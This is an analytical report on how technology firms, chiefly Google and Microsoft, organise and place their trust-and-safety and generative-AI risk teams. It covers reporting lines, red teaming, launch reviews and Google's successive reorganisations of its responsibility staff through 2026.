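# Where technology firms place trust-and-safety and generative-AI risk teams

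## What the teams do and where a firm can put them

Trust and safety (T&S) teams write and enforce an online service's rules against spam, fraud, abuse and harmful content. In *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) traces the name back to at least 1999, with eBay among its early users, and cites an estimate of more than 100,000 people in the occupation worldwide. Generative-AI risk teams are newer, and they identify, test for and limit harm from models that produce text, images, audio, video or code. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that the testers may belong to a responsible-AI office, the T&S division or the legal and compliance department.

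Firms seldom plan these teams and their placement in advance. T&S teams are "most often born in a crisis", according to *How to Build a Trust and Safety Team In a Year* by Maxim, Parecki and Cornett. The paper describes the video-call company Zoom, where one employee recalled being the entire T&S function in the spring of 2020. A firm that ran online services before it built AI models therefore tends to have an older safety function in one place and a newer one in another, and must decide whom each reports to.

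### The work of trust and safety

The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) publishes a curriculum for people in the field. Its *Key Elements of a Trust & Safety Team* divides the work into policy, where staff set the rules, and enforcement, where staff find violations and act on them. On a large service, a central policy group sets the general rules and a sub-team adapts them to particular products. TSPA's *Key Functions and Roles* gives the example of advertising, where a firm may restrict nudity more tightly than it does elsewhere.

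The team learns of violations when users report them or software flags them. The standard software for known illegal images is hash-matching, which computes a digital fingerprint of each upload and compares it with the fingerprints of images that reviewers have already confirmed as abuse. Classifiers, models that estimate how likely an item is to break a rule, can handle new material but make more mistakes. Investigators look for the people and networks behind the items. That is why *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) lists signal gathering and investigations alongside moderation and policy in its definition of the field.

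The teams' work needs engineers. For *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed 47 current and former trust-and-safety professionals, most of them managers or directors. One recalled the execution videos that the Islamic State group circulated around 2014 and 2015. His team took them down one at a time while other users uploaded them again. He said a thousand people could not have kept up, so he told the engineers to build a tool that would find every copy.

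Human reviewers handle the cases that software cannot settle. TSPA's *Setting Up Content Moderation Teams* describes outside vendors working through large queues under written procedures, while the firm's own employees handle the tens or hundreds of cases that need investigation, some of which go to the police. Vendors often have access to less information. For example, an off-site reviewer may judge a reported message without access to the rest of the sender's inbox.

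The reviewer can then demote the item (so fewer people see it), remove it or age-gate it, three measures mentioned in *Evaluating the Forces Shaping the Trust & Safety Industry* (2023) by Eissfeldt, who heads T&S work at the Wikimedia Foundation, and Mukherjee, who heads T&S research at Google. The next step up is to suspend the account. A user who disagrees can appeal to a second reviewer. Appeals also matter to the policy staff, because a run of reversals usually points to a badly drafted rule.

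### The work of a generative-AI risk team

Here, too, the work starts with rules. The published usage policy sets out what users may do with an AI product. The more detailed content rules behind it set out which requests the model should answer, which it should refuse, and what it should do with the many in between.

Testing comes next, mostly under the name of red teaming. The US military coined the term for playing the enemy in exercises, and in AI it means testing a system by trying to make it produce harmful results. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do this work or work close to it. They describe four steps in which the team guesses at the risks, designs tests, runs the attacks and proposes fixes. Daily work was often narrower. At one social-media platform, four people checking a bot that writes comments under users' posts divided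 up a list of keywords and discussed nothing beyond that list. An outside expert on a government chatbot worked from a list of four to five thousand restricted terms. The sample is small and several interviewees worked in universities, so the study is better evidence of how such work can go than of how often it goes that way.

Testers' findings should inform the safeguards, which are measures that prevent or limit harm. In safety training, engineers show the model examples of requests it should refuse, along with acceptable replies, and adjust it until it tends to respond that way. Filters are separate software that screens requests before they reach the model or outputs before the user sees them. After release, developers also monitor accounts for patterns, such as one person rewording a blocked request forty times. They combine these measures because none is sufficient alone. Ren and colleagues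 cite earlier research showing that training on human feedback cannot fully stop users who set out to manipulate a model.

A launch review is the check that a model or product must pass before release. A safety framework is a written scheme that names risks, tests and required safeguards across models or products, so reviewers can judge a launch against it.

### Where the two overlap and where they part

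The two teams deal with largely the same harms. Gillespie and colleagues find that the harm categories in AI red teaming are strikingly similar to those in content moderation: graphic violence, hate speech, harassment, sexual content, terrorism, self-harm, child abuse, and misinformation. The two kinds of work also draw on some of the same people. OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts, mainly from T&S and cybersecurity, to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Monitoring an AI product for abusive accounts is also essentially T&S work.

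T&S teams on a social network judge what users post, while a generative-AI risk team judges both what users ask for and what the firm's own product makes in reply. Stamos (2026), in *How do Tech Companies Work & the Basics of Trust and Safety Design*, a lecture in his Stanford course, calls generative tools "creation surfaces" for this reason. He also says the abusive actor may now be the AI system itself, which seems too strong for an ordinary image tool, where a person still types the request. But the difference has large practical consequences. A network can only react to a picture that already exists, whereas the maker of the tool can prevent it from being created. The maker's mistakes also affect more people, since a badly chosen change to a model affects every user who asks for anything similar, while a moderator's mistake affects one user's post.

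### Centralised, dispersed, and hub and spoke

TSPA's *Approaches to Trust & Safety* presents the choice between a centralised and a dispersed function as typically the first one a company makes.

In the centralised model, one team owns safety policy and enforcement for all products and advises product teams while they are still designing. TSPA credits this model with consistency, and with accountability because one person is responsible for all of the work. That person may also be included in high-level meetings. Because the team is separate from the business units, executives can come to see it as a cost and an obstacle, its relations with those units can sour, and product managers can stop inviting it to discussions of new services.

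TSPA describes three ways to structure a centralised team. A firm can divide it by function, with policy staff in one group and engineers in another. It can divide it by service, so that the shopping site and the cloud business each have a sub-team under the same head. Or it can divide it by type of abuse, with separate groups for spam, child safety and violent extremism, and a single policy team writing for all of them. The choice affects how prepared the firm is to launch a new product such as an image generator. If the team is divided by service, the firm has to fund and staff a new sub-team before launch. If it is divided by type of abuse, the child-safety group already exists, but it may know nothing about how models work.

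In the dispersed model, safety staff sit in several departments or product groups and report to the head of each, with no single head of T&S. They can influence a product early in its design, but enforcement can be inconsistent. TSPA gives the hypothetical example of a company whose services each build their own reporting form and send the reports to reviewers who never talk to one another, so the same post is found to break the rules on one service but not on another. Safety specialists whose boss is responsible for growth also have an incentive to agree with that boss.

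According to TSPA, most large technology companies have chosen the centralised model, though firms with several services that each have hundreds of millions of users or more also use hybrids. A single company can pursue different aims in different products. TSPA's *The Purpose and Role of T&S Teams* contrasts Google Search, which removes as little content as it can, with Google's advertising products.

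The most important hybrid here is the hub-and-spoke model, in which a central office sets the rules and staff inside product groups apply them. In principle, it combines consistency with closeness to the product. Much depends on who decides the pay and promotion of the staff in the product groups. If the product head does, this is a dispersed model with shared rules, but if the central office does, it is closer to a centralised team whose members sit in the product groups.

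TSPA's account draws on practitioners' experience, not measurement, and doesn't compare outcomes between firms that chose different structures. Blackwell, who ran workshops with 33 practitioners, notes that structures vary substantially between companies, partly because firms improvised them.

### What a reporting line controls

A reporting line is the chain of managers who set a team's budget, goals and promotions. Through these, the managers determine how many people the team has, whether it can work with a model before release, and whether its objection can delay a launch.

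Teams that prevent harm have trouble defending their budgets and headcount. Stamos tells his students that many executives regard trust and safety as a cost centre and a drag on the product, since it disables ads, slows development and blocks accounts. Eissfeldt and Mukherjee add that preventive work is hard to credit to anyone, because users never see the harm that did not happen. In AI, Ren and colleagues report a government project in which six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side.

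Access depends partly on timing. Eleven of the people in that study said that red teaming begins only after the software exists, and four said that it sometimes begins just before public release. By then, fixing a flaw in the basic design requires expensive rework, which managers resist. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the defenders should win because this would save trouble later. A team in that position may have full use of the model but no power to delay anything.

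The Digital Trust & Safety Partnership (DTSP), an industry group, asks member companies to evaluate risks during development, to include T&S staff or their equivalent, and to keep adjusting the product after launch. A company can do all of that without giving the T&S team the power to block a launch.

The departments that usually house these teams distribute these powers differently. *Advice for Building a World-Class Trust and Safety Function* (2024), an article by the executive-search firm Spencer Stuart that draws on interviews with T&S leaders, lists legal, operations and product as the most common. The firm recruits for these posts and so has an interest in presenting them as important, but its interviewees' main warning matches TSPA's.

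Safety staff in the product department hear about plans early and can change a design easily, but the department's goal is growth, and its managers may treat caution as an obstacle. Spencer Stuart's interviewees preferred that the trust-and-safety leader be a peer of the product leader.

An operations department suits high-volume work, such as handling queues, managing vendors and providing round-the-clock cover. T&S teams there typically report to the chief operating officer, which TSPA sees as a sign of close alignment with the business and a risk when safety and revenue conflict. They also tend to start work on a product after it has shipped. The legal department has influence within the company because few executives overrule a lawyer lightly, but TSPA expects a team there to lean towards compliance and have little direct influence on new products. Public-policy departments deal with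 governments and the press, so a safety team inside one has to wonder whether a decision to leave up a politician's post was based on the rules or on those relationships. TSPA sees reporting directly to the chief executive as a sign of priority, though the chief executive may have little time for the details.

Firms less often place a whole T&S function in engineering, but engineering suits parts of it, because a team that can write its own filter does not have to wait for another department to do it. The weakness is that the same people may end up both finding faults and fixing them. In Ren and colleagues' study, three of the 17 interviewees were engineers who also worked as red teamers.

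The older T&S literature hardly mentions placing the team in research, because social networks had no reason to consider it. The placement makes sense at a firm that trains models, because researchers work with a model months before anyone else and safety training happens only there. But a research group usually lacks the daily user reports from which it could learn what people are trying to do. Practitioners disagree about independence, meaning a safety team's ability to report findings and object without depending on those whose work it judges, and the issue is sharpest when the team is in research.

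### An invented example: one picture, two products

Suppose a firm owns an image generator and a social network. The network's T&S team reports to the chief operating officer, and the generative-AI risk team sits in research. A student uses the image generator to turn a photograph of a classmate into a sexual picture, then posts it on the network. The firm does not know whether the classmate is seventeen or nineteen. X, a social network, and xAI, which makes an image generator, have had to deal with a real case of this kind.

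The network's content-policy staff wrote their ban on sharing intimate pictures without consent with leaked photographs in mind, and the risk team wrote its rule for the tool's outputs with celebrities in mind. Both rules are sensible, but the picture is not a photograph and the classmate is not famous, so a reviewer on either side can read the rule and conclude that it does not apply. If the classmate is under eighteen, the case belongs to the child-safety specialists under a much stricter rule, but they work for the network and had no part in drafting the tool's rule.

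Research engineers do the safety training, with advice from the risk team. They need realistic examples of what abusers ask for, and the best record of that is the network's file of user reports about fake pictures, which the T&S team holds. If no one has arranged for the engineers to learn from that file, they invent their own examples and the model learns to refuse only crude requests. The earlier decision about whether to leave sexual images in the training data matters at least as much. The developers made that decision, and neither safety team manages them.

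A filter that reads only the text of a request cannot detect that a name belongs to a classmate. A better filter would also check the images, and would return nothing when a user uploads a photograph of a real person and the result is sexual. Engineers can build this, but people will disagree about how strict to make it, because a strict setting also blocks swimwear advertisements and medical drawings. If the product manager chooses the setting, customers whose harmless requests fail will complain to that manager, but the classmate, who is not a customer, will not. The risk team in this firm can recommend a stricter setting but cannot impose one.

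At the launch review, the research division examines the model, and the network's own reviewers examine a new button that posts a picture straight from the tool. The model passes because its error rate on sexual requests is low, and the button passes because all it does is post pictures. Neither group considers whether a low error rate is good enough when a user can send each failure to the victim's school friends with one click. A T&S representative at the model review would probably have asked, and a joint review of the two products would have made the question hard to avoid.

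Once the picture is on the network, detecting it is the T&S team's job. Hash-matching fails because a new picture has no fingerprint on any list. Stamos makes this point about AI-generated child abuse material in general, and cites 440,419 reports of it in the first half of 2025 to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports. That figure is a poor guide to the number of pictures, because one large company changing what it reports could change the total a great deal. A classifier may notice that the picture is sexual, but that alone breaks no rule if the network permits adult content. The image tool could have marked the file as generated from an uploaded photograph, which would settle the matter if the risk team had added the mark and the network's engineers had built something to read it. Otherwise, the firm waits for the classmate to report the post. The report may then go to an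 outside vendor, whose reviewer can see the post but not the request that produced it.

Suppose that the reviewer correctly removes the post and suspends the account. The ban covers only the network, so the student's account on the image tool, which a different team runs on a different system, still works that evening. Or the risk team may have caught the student through its monitoring and closed the tool account an hour after the first picture, but nobody told the network's staff to look for what had already been posted. If the classmate is a minor, the law-enforcement response staff have to make a report, and they will need records from both systems.

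On the network, repair means finding the other copies, adding the picture's fingerprint to the list so that it cannot return, and answering the classmate, all of which T&S teams have practice in. Repair also means making sure that the tool no longer produces such pictures, which requires carrying the request back to the people who train the model and set the filter. TSPA's *Teams and Roles* includes suggestions for safeguards among the things that investigators deliver, so this step is a recognised part of the job. But in this firm the investigators would send their suggestion to a division with a different boss and its own quarterly goals, while their own records show the case as closed.

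Putting both teams under one head would deal with the ban and the repair with fairly little effort, and would probably have caught the mismatch between the rules. A hub-and-spoke office could also catch the mismatch, but it is less certain to deal with the ban, which needs shared account systems as well as shared policy. Neither arrangement would do much by itself about the training data or the strictness of the filter. To change those, the safety staff would need early access to the model and some power over its release, and the developers' managers would have to grant both.

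## Google: responsibility teams moved between research, trust and safety, and global affairs

Google runs Search, YouTube, an advertising business and the Android phone system, and it builds Gemini, the family of models behind its chatbot of the same name. Its trust-and-safety staff wrote rules for its other services long before Gemini existed. The people who assessed its AI worked separately, in Google Research, in an office that checked projects against a published charter, and in DeepMind, the London laboratory that now develops Gemini. Google has rearranged these groups five times since 2021.

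| Date | Team | Where Google put it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Teams working on responsible AI | Under one executive, Marian Croak |
| 2022 | Responsible Innovation, the office that reviewed projects | Office of Compliance and Integrity |
| Early 2024 | About 90% of Responsible Innovation | Trust and safety, in the global affairs division |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams in Google Research | Google DeepMind |
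| September 2026 (announced in August) | DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people | Global affairs |

Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, heads its global affairs division. Its staff handle legal matters, deal with governments and write content policy. In early 2024, the division also included the trust and safety department.

### A charter and an office to apply it

Google launched its AI Principles in 2018, with seven objectives, including avoiding unfair bias and testing AI for safety, and four kinds of application it would not pursue, such as weapons. That year Jen Gennai, who had led user research in trust and safety, founded the Responsible Innovation team (RESIN) to apply the principles to products. She drew on experts in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*.

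Google's responsible-AI researchers studied the same problems as its project reviewers but had a different boss. Grant and Bass (2021), in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, reported that Google put its responsible-AI teams under Croak to stabilise the groups working on ethics research and products. Croak and Gennai (2023) introduced the company's yearly report on the Principles together in *Responsible AI*, Croak as vice-president for Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology and Gennai as director of Responsible Innovation. Croak's centre belonged to Google Research, while Gennai's team reviewed other people's projects. Later moves sent the researchers and reviewers to different parts of the company.

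The reviewers moved first, into Google's Office of Compliance and Integrity. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) says that the company expanded the team and moved it there "for more centralized governance across all Google product areas", and presents this as a sign that its governance was maturing. No staff objection seems to have reached the press. The compliance office was probably already part of Walker's organisation, since Stanford Law School's *Kent Walker* (2017) puts him in charge of Google's legal and compliance affairs. If so, the transfer of early 2024 took most of the team from one part of his organisation to another.

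### How the reviews worked in 2022

Project teams requested reviews through an internal website, where the office also kept case studies and guidance. The reviewers applied a written risk assessment. They treated risk as the size of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency, so on a strict reading, a harm a thousand times worse than another but a thousand times rarer gets the same score. They assessed inherent risk, the risk before any safeguards, and matched safeguards to it.

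Google also counted the harm of not launching a product. Its example was software that helps specialists diagnose disease, because patients lose out if the company holds it back. This is a fair point, though product managers usually raise it themselves. The multiplication is also less exact than it looks, since a reviewer must first decide how large a harm is, and nobody has a scale that covers both a humiliating picture and a wrong diagnosis. But the framework gave both sides a stated standard to argue about, which many firms lacked at the time.

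A reviewer could approve a project, approve it with recommendations or ask for a broader rework. Google said that the central team carried out hundreds of reviews in 2022, including some requested by the teams behind Search, YouTube, Ads and the Assistant. LaMDA, a language model that Google built before Gemini, went through eleven reviews. By Google's account, most projects were approved once their developers applied the reviewers' suggestions.

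Cloud, the hardware business and the health business each had their own version of the ethics review, an arrangement close to the hub-and-spoke model. Cloud, for instance, used two types of assessment suited to business customers. The central office also relied on employee volunteers, who spent up to a fifth of their working hours advising and helping to stress-test products. The number of volunteers grew during the year from 75 to 423, in 98 offices.

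In 2022 Google's reviewers saw that letting its two text-to-image models, Parti and Imagen, generate people freely would allow deepfakes, violent scenes and pornography. Google blocked all images of people, even in internal testing. Employees who tried the models were disappointed, partly because rival tools could draw people, so the researchers looked for a narrower rule. They generated 20,000 synthetic faces and found that an existing classifier could pick out the photorealistic ones. They then allowed images of people as long as no face looked like a photograph.

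That dealt with impersonation but not with stereotypes. Small internal assessments found that Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes, and Google decided not to release the model publicly at that point. Companies choose which cases to publish, so this one is probably not typical. Still, reviewers raised a concern before launch, engineers had time to test a remedy, and Google waited when the remedy proved incomplete. Ren and colleagues found much less favourable timing in the projects they studied.

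### Most of the office goes to trust and safety

Gennai left Google in early 2024. According to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, about 90% of her team moved to the trust and safety team within global affairs, and employees doubted whether the company could still keep its promise to develop AI responsibly. BTW Media reports that the remaining 10% stayed in Responsible Innovation and that Sara Tangdall, another influential member, left in the same month as Gennai. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, had just made responsible AI development his top priority for the year.

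Pichai gave a reason a few months later in *Building for our AI future*, a note to employees that Google published. He wrote that the company had recently moved "other responsibility teams" into central T&S, where it was putting more money into testing AI. He did not name Responsible Innovation, but the description and the timing fit. The reason makes some sense, as T&S already had people who knew how users misuse products, and Gennai herself had come from there. It is less clear what the reviewers would do after the move. In 2022 they had looked at datasets and proposals for future applications, early in a product's life, while T&S staff have traditionally worked on services that people already use.

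The new arrangement came under strain within weeks. In February 2024, T&S staff had to help fix Gemini, which was producing historically false images of people. According to ITPro Today's *Google Trims Jobs in Trust and Safety* (2024), a Bloomberg report, a manager emailed T&S employees to ask for several volunteers per time block over the weekend so that the company could begin "rapid adversarial testing on high priority topics". Pichai told all employees that teams were working around the clock and that Gemini's answers had already improved substantially on a wide range of prompts.

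Google was cutting jobs in the same department that week. It planned to cut fewer than 10 of the roughly 250 people in the T&S solutions group. One of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the cuts spared people who worked directly on Gemini. Google said reorganising the group would let it support AI products better and eventually add more T&S roles. The cuts are too small to show much about the company's priorities.

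The weekend work is more informative because Google had to ask for volunteers to look for failures in a product the public already had. Bloomberg's sources also said that staff who worked on the safety and accuracy of Google's AI, including some in trust and safety, had felt disempowered for a year while the company released products faster to keep up with rivals such as OpenAI. Their complaint was about the pace set by people above them, which would have affected RESIN's former reviewers in either department.

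### Research's responsible AI teams go to DeepMind

In his April note, Pichai also moved the Responsible AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google was gathering all its work on building large models in DeepMind at the time. Pichai argued that the two transfers made responsibility clearer at each level and strengthened the feedback between models, products and users.

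Under the plan, research staff who could influence a model during training would work beside its developers, and staff who tested and reviewed products would work in T&S, which covers the whole company. Google also began to standardise its launch requirements for features that use AI. The plan didn't specify how a finding would get from one group to the other, and the invented case of the classmate's picture depended on that step. Pichai opened the note by saying that he wanted to simplify decisions and help people work faster, so the safety changes were part of a reorganisation whose main purpose was speed.

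After this transfer, the press reported employees' frustration with the merging of Google's AI teams in general, rather than with the transfer in particular. PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products* relays a June 2024 Bloomberg Businessweek article for which reporters interviewed about two dozen employees.

By then DeepMind had its own review body, the Responsibility and Safety Council, which evaluates research, projects and outside collaborations against the AI Principles. In March 2026, Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page listed Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility, as the council's co-chairs. A second group, the AGI Safety Council under co-founder Shane Legg, dealt with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future system about as capable as a person across most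 tasks. Staff prepared the material for the Responsibility and Safety Council. A DeepMind job advertisement that BYP Network reposted in June 2026 sought someone to assess models' safety performance and real-world impact and to advise the council on the results.

DeepMind describes the council's role as evaluating, advising and partnering with research and product teams. None of those words implies a veto.

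### From written policy to launch

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, describes how the company decides on a release. Laurie Richardson, the vice-president who heads trust and safety, wrote the foreword, which suggests that her department has a large part in the process.

The process starts with two sets of rules that apply across products. The content safety policies cover what the models produce in text, images, audio or video, in areas such as child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information. The Prohibited Use Policy governs how people use Google's generative tools. With both, a reviewer can judge an output without proving what the user intended, and can suspend a user who has broken the rules even if the model refused every request.

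Google covers the most severe risks in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Framework. It sets Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. The levels cover risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google has added one for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. Reviewers assess everyday harms by how well a model follows the content policies, and extreme risks by how capable the model is. A sexual image of a classmate falls under the content policies, because generating it would not bring a model to a Critical Capability Level.

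The next step is testing. Scaled evaluations run large numbers of test prompts through a model to measure how often it breaks a known rule, while red teaming looks for failures that no one wrote a test for. Google's Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, or nearly one a day. They covered text, audio, images, video and AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The figure is hard to interpret because Google doesn't say alongside it how long an exercise lasted, what the testers found or how many findings delayed a release.

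A separate Novel AI Testing team evaluates new kinds of products, such as agents and Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Gemini draw on a user's data. For agents, Google built a closed imitation of the web to keep tests from harming real sites. Automated tools run further attacks, and outside evaluators such as Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute assess some models. Outside testers don't depend on Google's managers for promotion, but Google decides what access they get and when.

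Engineers then act on the results with safety training, filters and what Google calls conditional system instructions, which steer the model in particular situations. Product teams can also stage a release by country and language, and Google applies stricter protections to users under 18.

Google then makes launch decisions on two separate tracks. DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves the release of models. Applications that use a model, such as the Gemini app or a new Chrome feature, go through a central set of expert risk reviews and further forums for particular kinds of application. This division is practical because there are many applications and comparatively few models.

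It also means that the division that builds a model approves its release. Google names no members of the forum in this passage, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone from T&S or the responsibility team has a vote, or what happens when a member objects. The application track looks more independent because central experts review product teams' work, but they receive a model that DeepMind has already approved. They can ask for a stricter filter around it, but demanding that DeepMind train it differently would be much harder.

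Gemini 3 is Google's main example of the process at work. Google says the model had the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any of its AI models up to then, and it published a report explaining how it had tested the model against the Critical Capability Levels and why it considered the release safe. The report is a useful public record of a decision to release a model, but there is no comparable record of a model that the forum held back, so it's difficult to say how demanding the forum is.

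After launch, software and human reviewers monitor products for misuse, and staff study usage logs, user reports and social media posts for problems that testing missed. Google also has an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet board members, which discusses long-term risks and opportunities and makes recommendations to the board and management. The council does not appear to take part in individual launches.

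### The September 2026 move

In August 2026, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, took over. In Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis wrote that he would work with Pichai on strategic and global AGI matters and advise the new leaders. Fortune (2026) reported that staff in the London office were shocked, and that some wondered whether Google was shifting power from London to its headquarters in Mountain View, California.

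Later that month, employees learned from an internal email that the AI responsibility team would leave DeepMind for global affairs. Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal saw the email and broke the story, according to Drecksler's *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). The other accounts mostly repeat her reporting, so their agreement adds little confirmation. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the transfer to early September and describes it as part of a wider reorganisation.

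The team has roughly 90 people and does more than review content. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, its members tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. It is unclear how many of them had come from Google Research in 2024.

Staff objected that their research might lose its independence in a division that handles lobbying and public policy. They also feared that they would see less of the Gemini developers' work, and would then fail to ask the right research questions or detect threats. Some asked to transfer to research groups staying in DeepMind, but managers refused.

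The second objection is more concrete. A tester who checks models for dangerous knowledge of biology needs to know whether the next model will have new tools, longer memory or different training data, since each can change what a user could do with it. Developers discuss these changes months before a release. A tester in another division can still ask about them, but first has to know that they are being discussed.

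The staff expected to lose independence by moving to global affairs, even though they were leaving the division whose models they test. They thought pressure from a lobbying department would be worse than pressure from colleagues who build the models. Both kinds of pressure are real, and whether the move reduces their independence depends on how global affairs responds the first time the team produces a finding that would embarrass the company in front of a regulator.

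Google replied that many of its teams work on AI safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". This is hard to reconcile with Pichai's note of April 2024, when he moved responsible-AI staff into DeepMind so that they would be near the models. Two years later, the company moved such staff out to bring them closer to one another. Each reason is sensible by itself, but Google did not explain in its reply why being near the models had come to matter less, or how the team would stay near them.

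King gave her staff assurances about access to DeepMind, computing power, headcount and publication outside the company, according to Darth Sahara (2026), *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT that draws on the American business publication Quartz. These subjects closely match what a reporting line controls.

Some of these assurances will be harder to keep than others. The team's new managers can protect its headcount because they will now set its budget. Access depends on people in DeepMind who do not work for Walker. Computing power is scarce at every firm that trains large models, and testers will presumably compete with developers for it. Publication may be the most sensitive, because the division that argues Google's case to governments could have a say over papers that those governments might quote. Any of these assurances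 would also lapse if the manager who gave it lost the authority to keep it.

The transfer may also affect the Responsibility and Safety Council, which King co-chaired in March and which relied on the kind of analysis her team produced. If she and her staff now work in global affairs, either the council has a chair from outside DeepMind, which might strengthen it, or DeepMind has to replace both her and the analysts.

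### Whom trust and safety reports to

Google's reply makes most sense if the responsibility team is joining people who do similar work, so much depends on where T&S itself sits. Walker's title in 2017 was senior vice-president for legal, policy, trust and safety, and Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm. When Google promoted him to lead global affairs in 2018, 9to5Google listed the head of T&S among the people in his new remit. In early 2024, Digital Watch described T&S as part of global affairs.

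Google does not appear to have said publicly who T&S currently reports to. Google's *Laurie Richardson* describes her as the leader of the global team that develops the policies and technology protecting users from abuse, but names no superior. A May 2026 version of Evidence Action's *Kent Walker* lists his teams' responsibilities as legal matters, government affairs, content policy and responsible innovation. TechNet's *Kent Walker*, from September, replaces responsible innovation with philanthropy. Neither biography mentions T&S, but people shorten biographies for many reasons, so the omission is weak evidence that the department has left his organization. T&S probably still reports to Walker.

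If that is right, global affairs suits the responsibility team better than the phrase "lobbying and public policy" suggests. The team would share a division with the T&S department, whose staff write rules and test products, and with whatever remains of RESIN. Walker also has a longer history with AI reviews than most chief lawyers. He oversaw the creation of the AI Principles and later became chair of Google's Advanced Technology Review Council. The responsibility and T&S teams would also have a single head, which the firm in the invented example lacked.

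Walker would also answer for the company's relations with governments, its legal defence and the staff who look for faults in its models. DeepMind's forum would still approve the models, so a responsibility team that used to sit in the same division would have to raise objections from outside, through a reporting line that meets DeepMind's only at or near the chief executive. That could work well if Pichai takes Walker's objections seriously, but badly for the many smaller concerns that nobody would take to a chief executive, such as a filter setting or an extra week of testing.

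No outlet seems to have reported how the move has affected the team's testing, size or access to Gemini. The closest account, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), reported in November that DeepMind employees in London were growing frustrated with legally binding limits on what they may say. No evidence ties their complaint to the transfer. But if the same limits cover the responsibility team, they would restrict the outside publication that King had tried to reassure her staff about.

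## Microsoft: a central office and one standard for all products

Microsoft set up a central office for AI policy in 2019 and has kept it while changing the rules and programmes around it, whereas Google moved its responsibility staff from one division to another. Microsoft sells Windows, office software and cloud computing, runs the Bing search engine and owns the professional network LinkedIn. Its AI assistants, most of them called Copilot, run on models from OpenAI and other suppliers as well as on Microsoft's own. The central office therefore writes rules for products that many teams build in very different ways.

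### The Office and its network

The Office of Responsible AI grew out of Aether, an internal committee that advised the company on difficult uses of AI. Natasha Crampton, formerly the committee's chief counsel, leads the office as chief responsible AI officer. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, her staff decide which new policies the company needs, draft them with researchers, engineers and lawyers, and advise product teams on the law. They also run the Sensitive Uses process, a review for AI that could seriously affect people's lives.

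In an online course for other organisations, Microsoft calls its structure hub and spoke, with the senior leadership team, the Office and Aether at the centre. In each division, a corporate vice-president is accountable for following the rules and a division lead runs the process. Since 2020, "champions" in the product groups have helped their colleagues apply the rules.

The champions work inside product groups, so the product side probably controls their pay and promotion. If so, this part of Microsoft's structure is closer to a dispersed model, and the company's central authority depends on the Office's reviews.

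The vice-presidents sit on the Responsible AI Council, which meets every quarter under Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. Scott's role gives engineering a say in the Council's leadership. Staff also report progress to the board's committee on environmental, social and public policy. It is less clear who manages Crampton. She and Smith signed the foreword to the 2024 transparency report. Teresa Hutson, a corporate vice-president, signed the next one, and Crampton signed the 2026 edition alone. Microsoft lists legal expertise and public policy among the Office's functions, so the Office probably belongs to Smith's part of the company, which handles legal affairs and relations with governments.

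### Engineers, testers and digital-safety staff

While the Office drafts a policy, a separate Responsible AI engineering team builds the tools and writes the technical instructions that go with it. Together they explain both to product engineers before the policy takes effect.

Much of the tooling measures how often a product gives harmful replies. One AI model plays a hostile user and talks to the product. Another labels the product's replies, following instructions that human experts wrote, and staff check its labels against human ones. Product teams use the share of harmful replies to decide which safeguards to add. They can also use ready-made filters, such as Prompt Shields, which detects attempts to make a model break its rules.

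Shared tools probably give the Office more influence than a written rule alone would, because a busy team will use a test that already exists. But the tests have limits. Microsoft acknowledges in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) that its researchers found weaknesses in common red-teaming measures and in the use of one AI system to judge another, and that these weaknesses can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety.

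Microsoft also has an AI Red Team, which it founded in 2018 to look for security flaws and later extended to other harms. The team works independently of product teams but generally tests only products that the company has designated high-risk, so whoever sets the risk level largely decides whether a product gets independent red teaming. For other products, according to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the developers usually do their own red teaming and reviewers check the results before launch.

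The Office's relation to the digital-safety staff, who handle abuse on consumer services, is much less clear. One point of contact is the Microsoft Security Response Center, where outsiders report both security flaws and harmful AI outputs. Its staff rate both kinds of report on a single severity scale. Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit handles organised abuse. In early 2025 it went to court against a group that had used stolen customer credentials to get into generative-AI services, altered what the services could do and resold the access.

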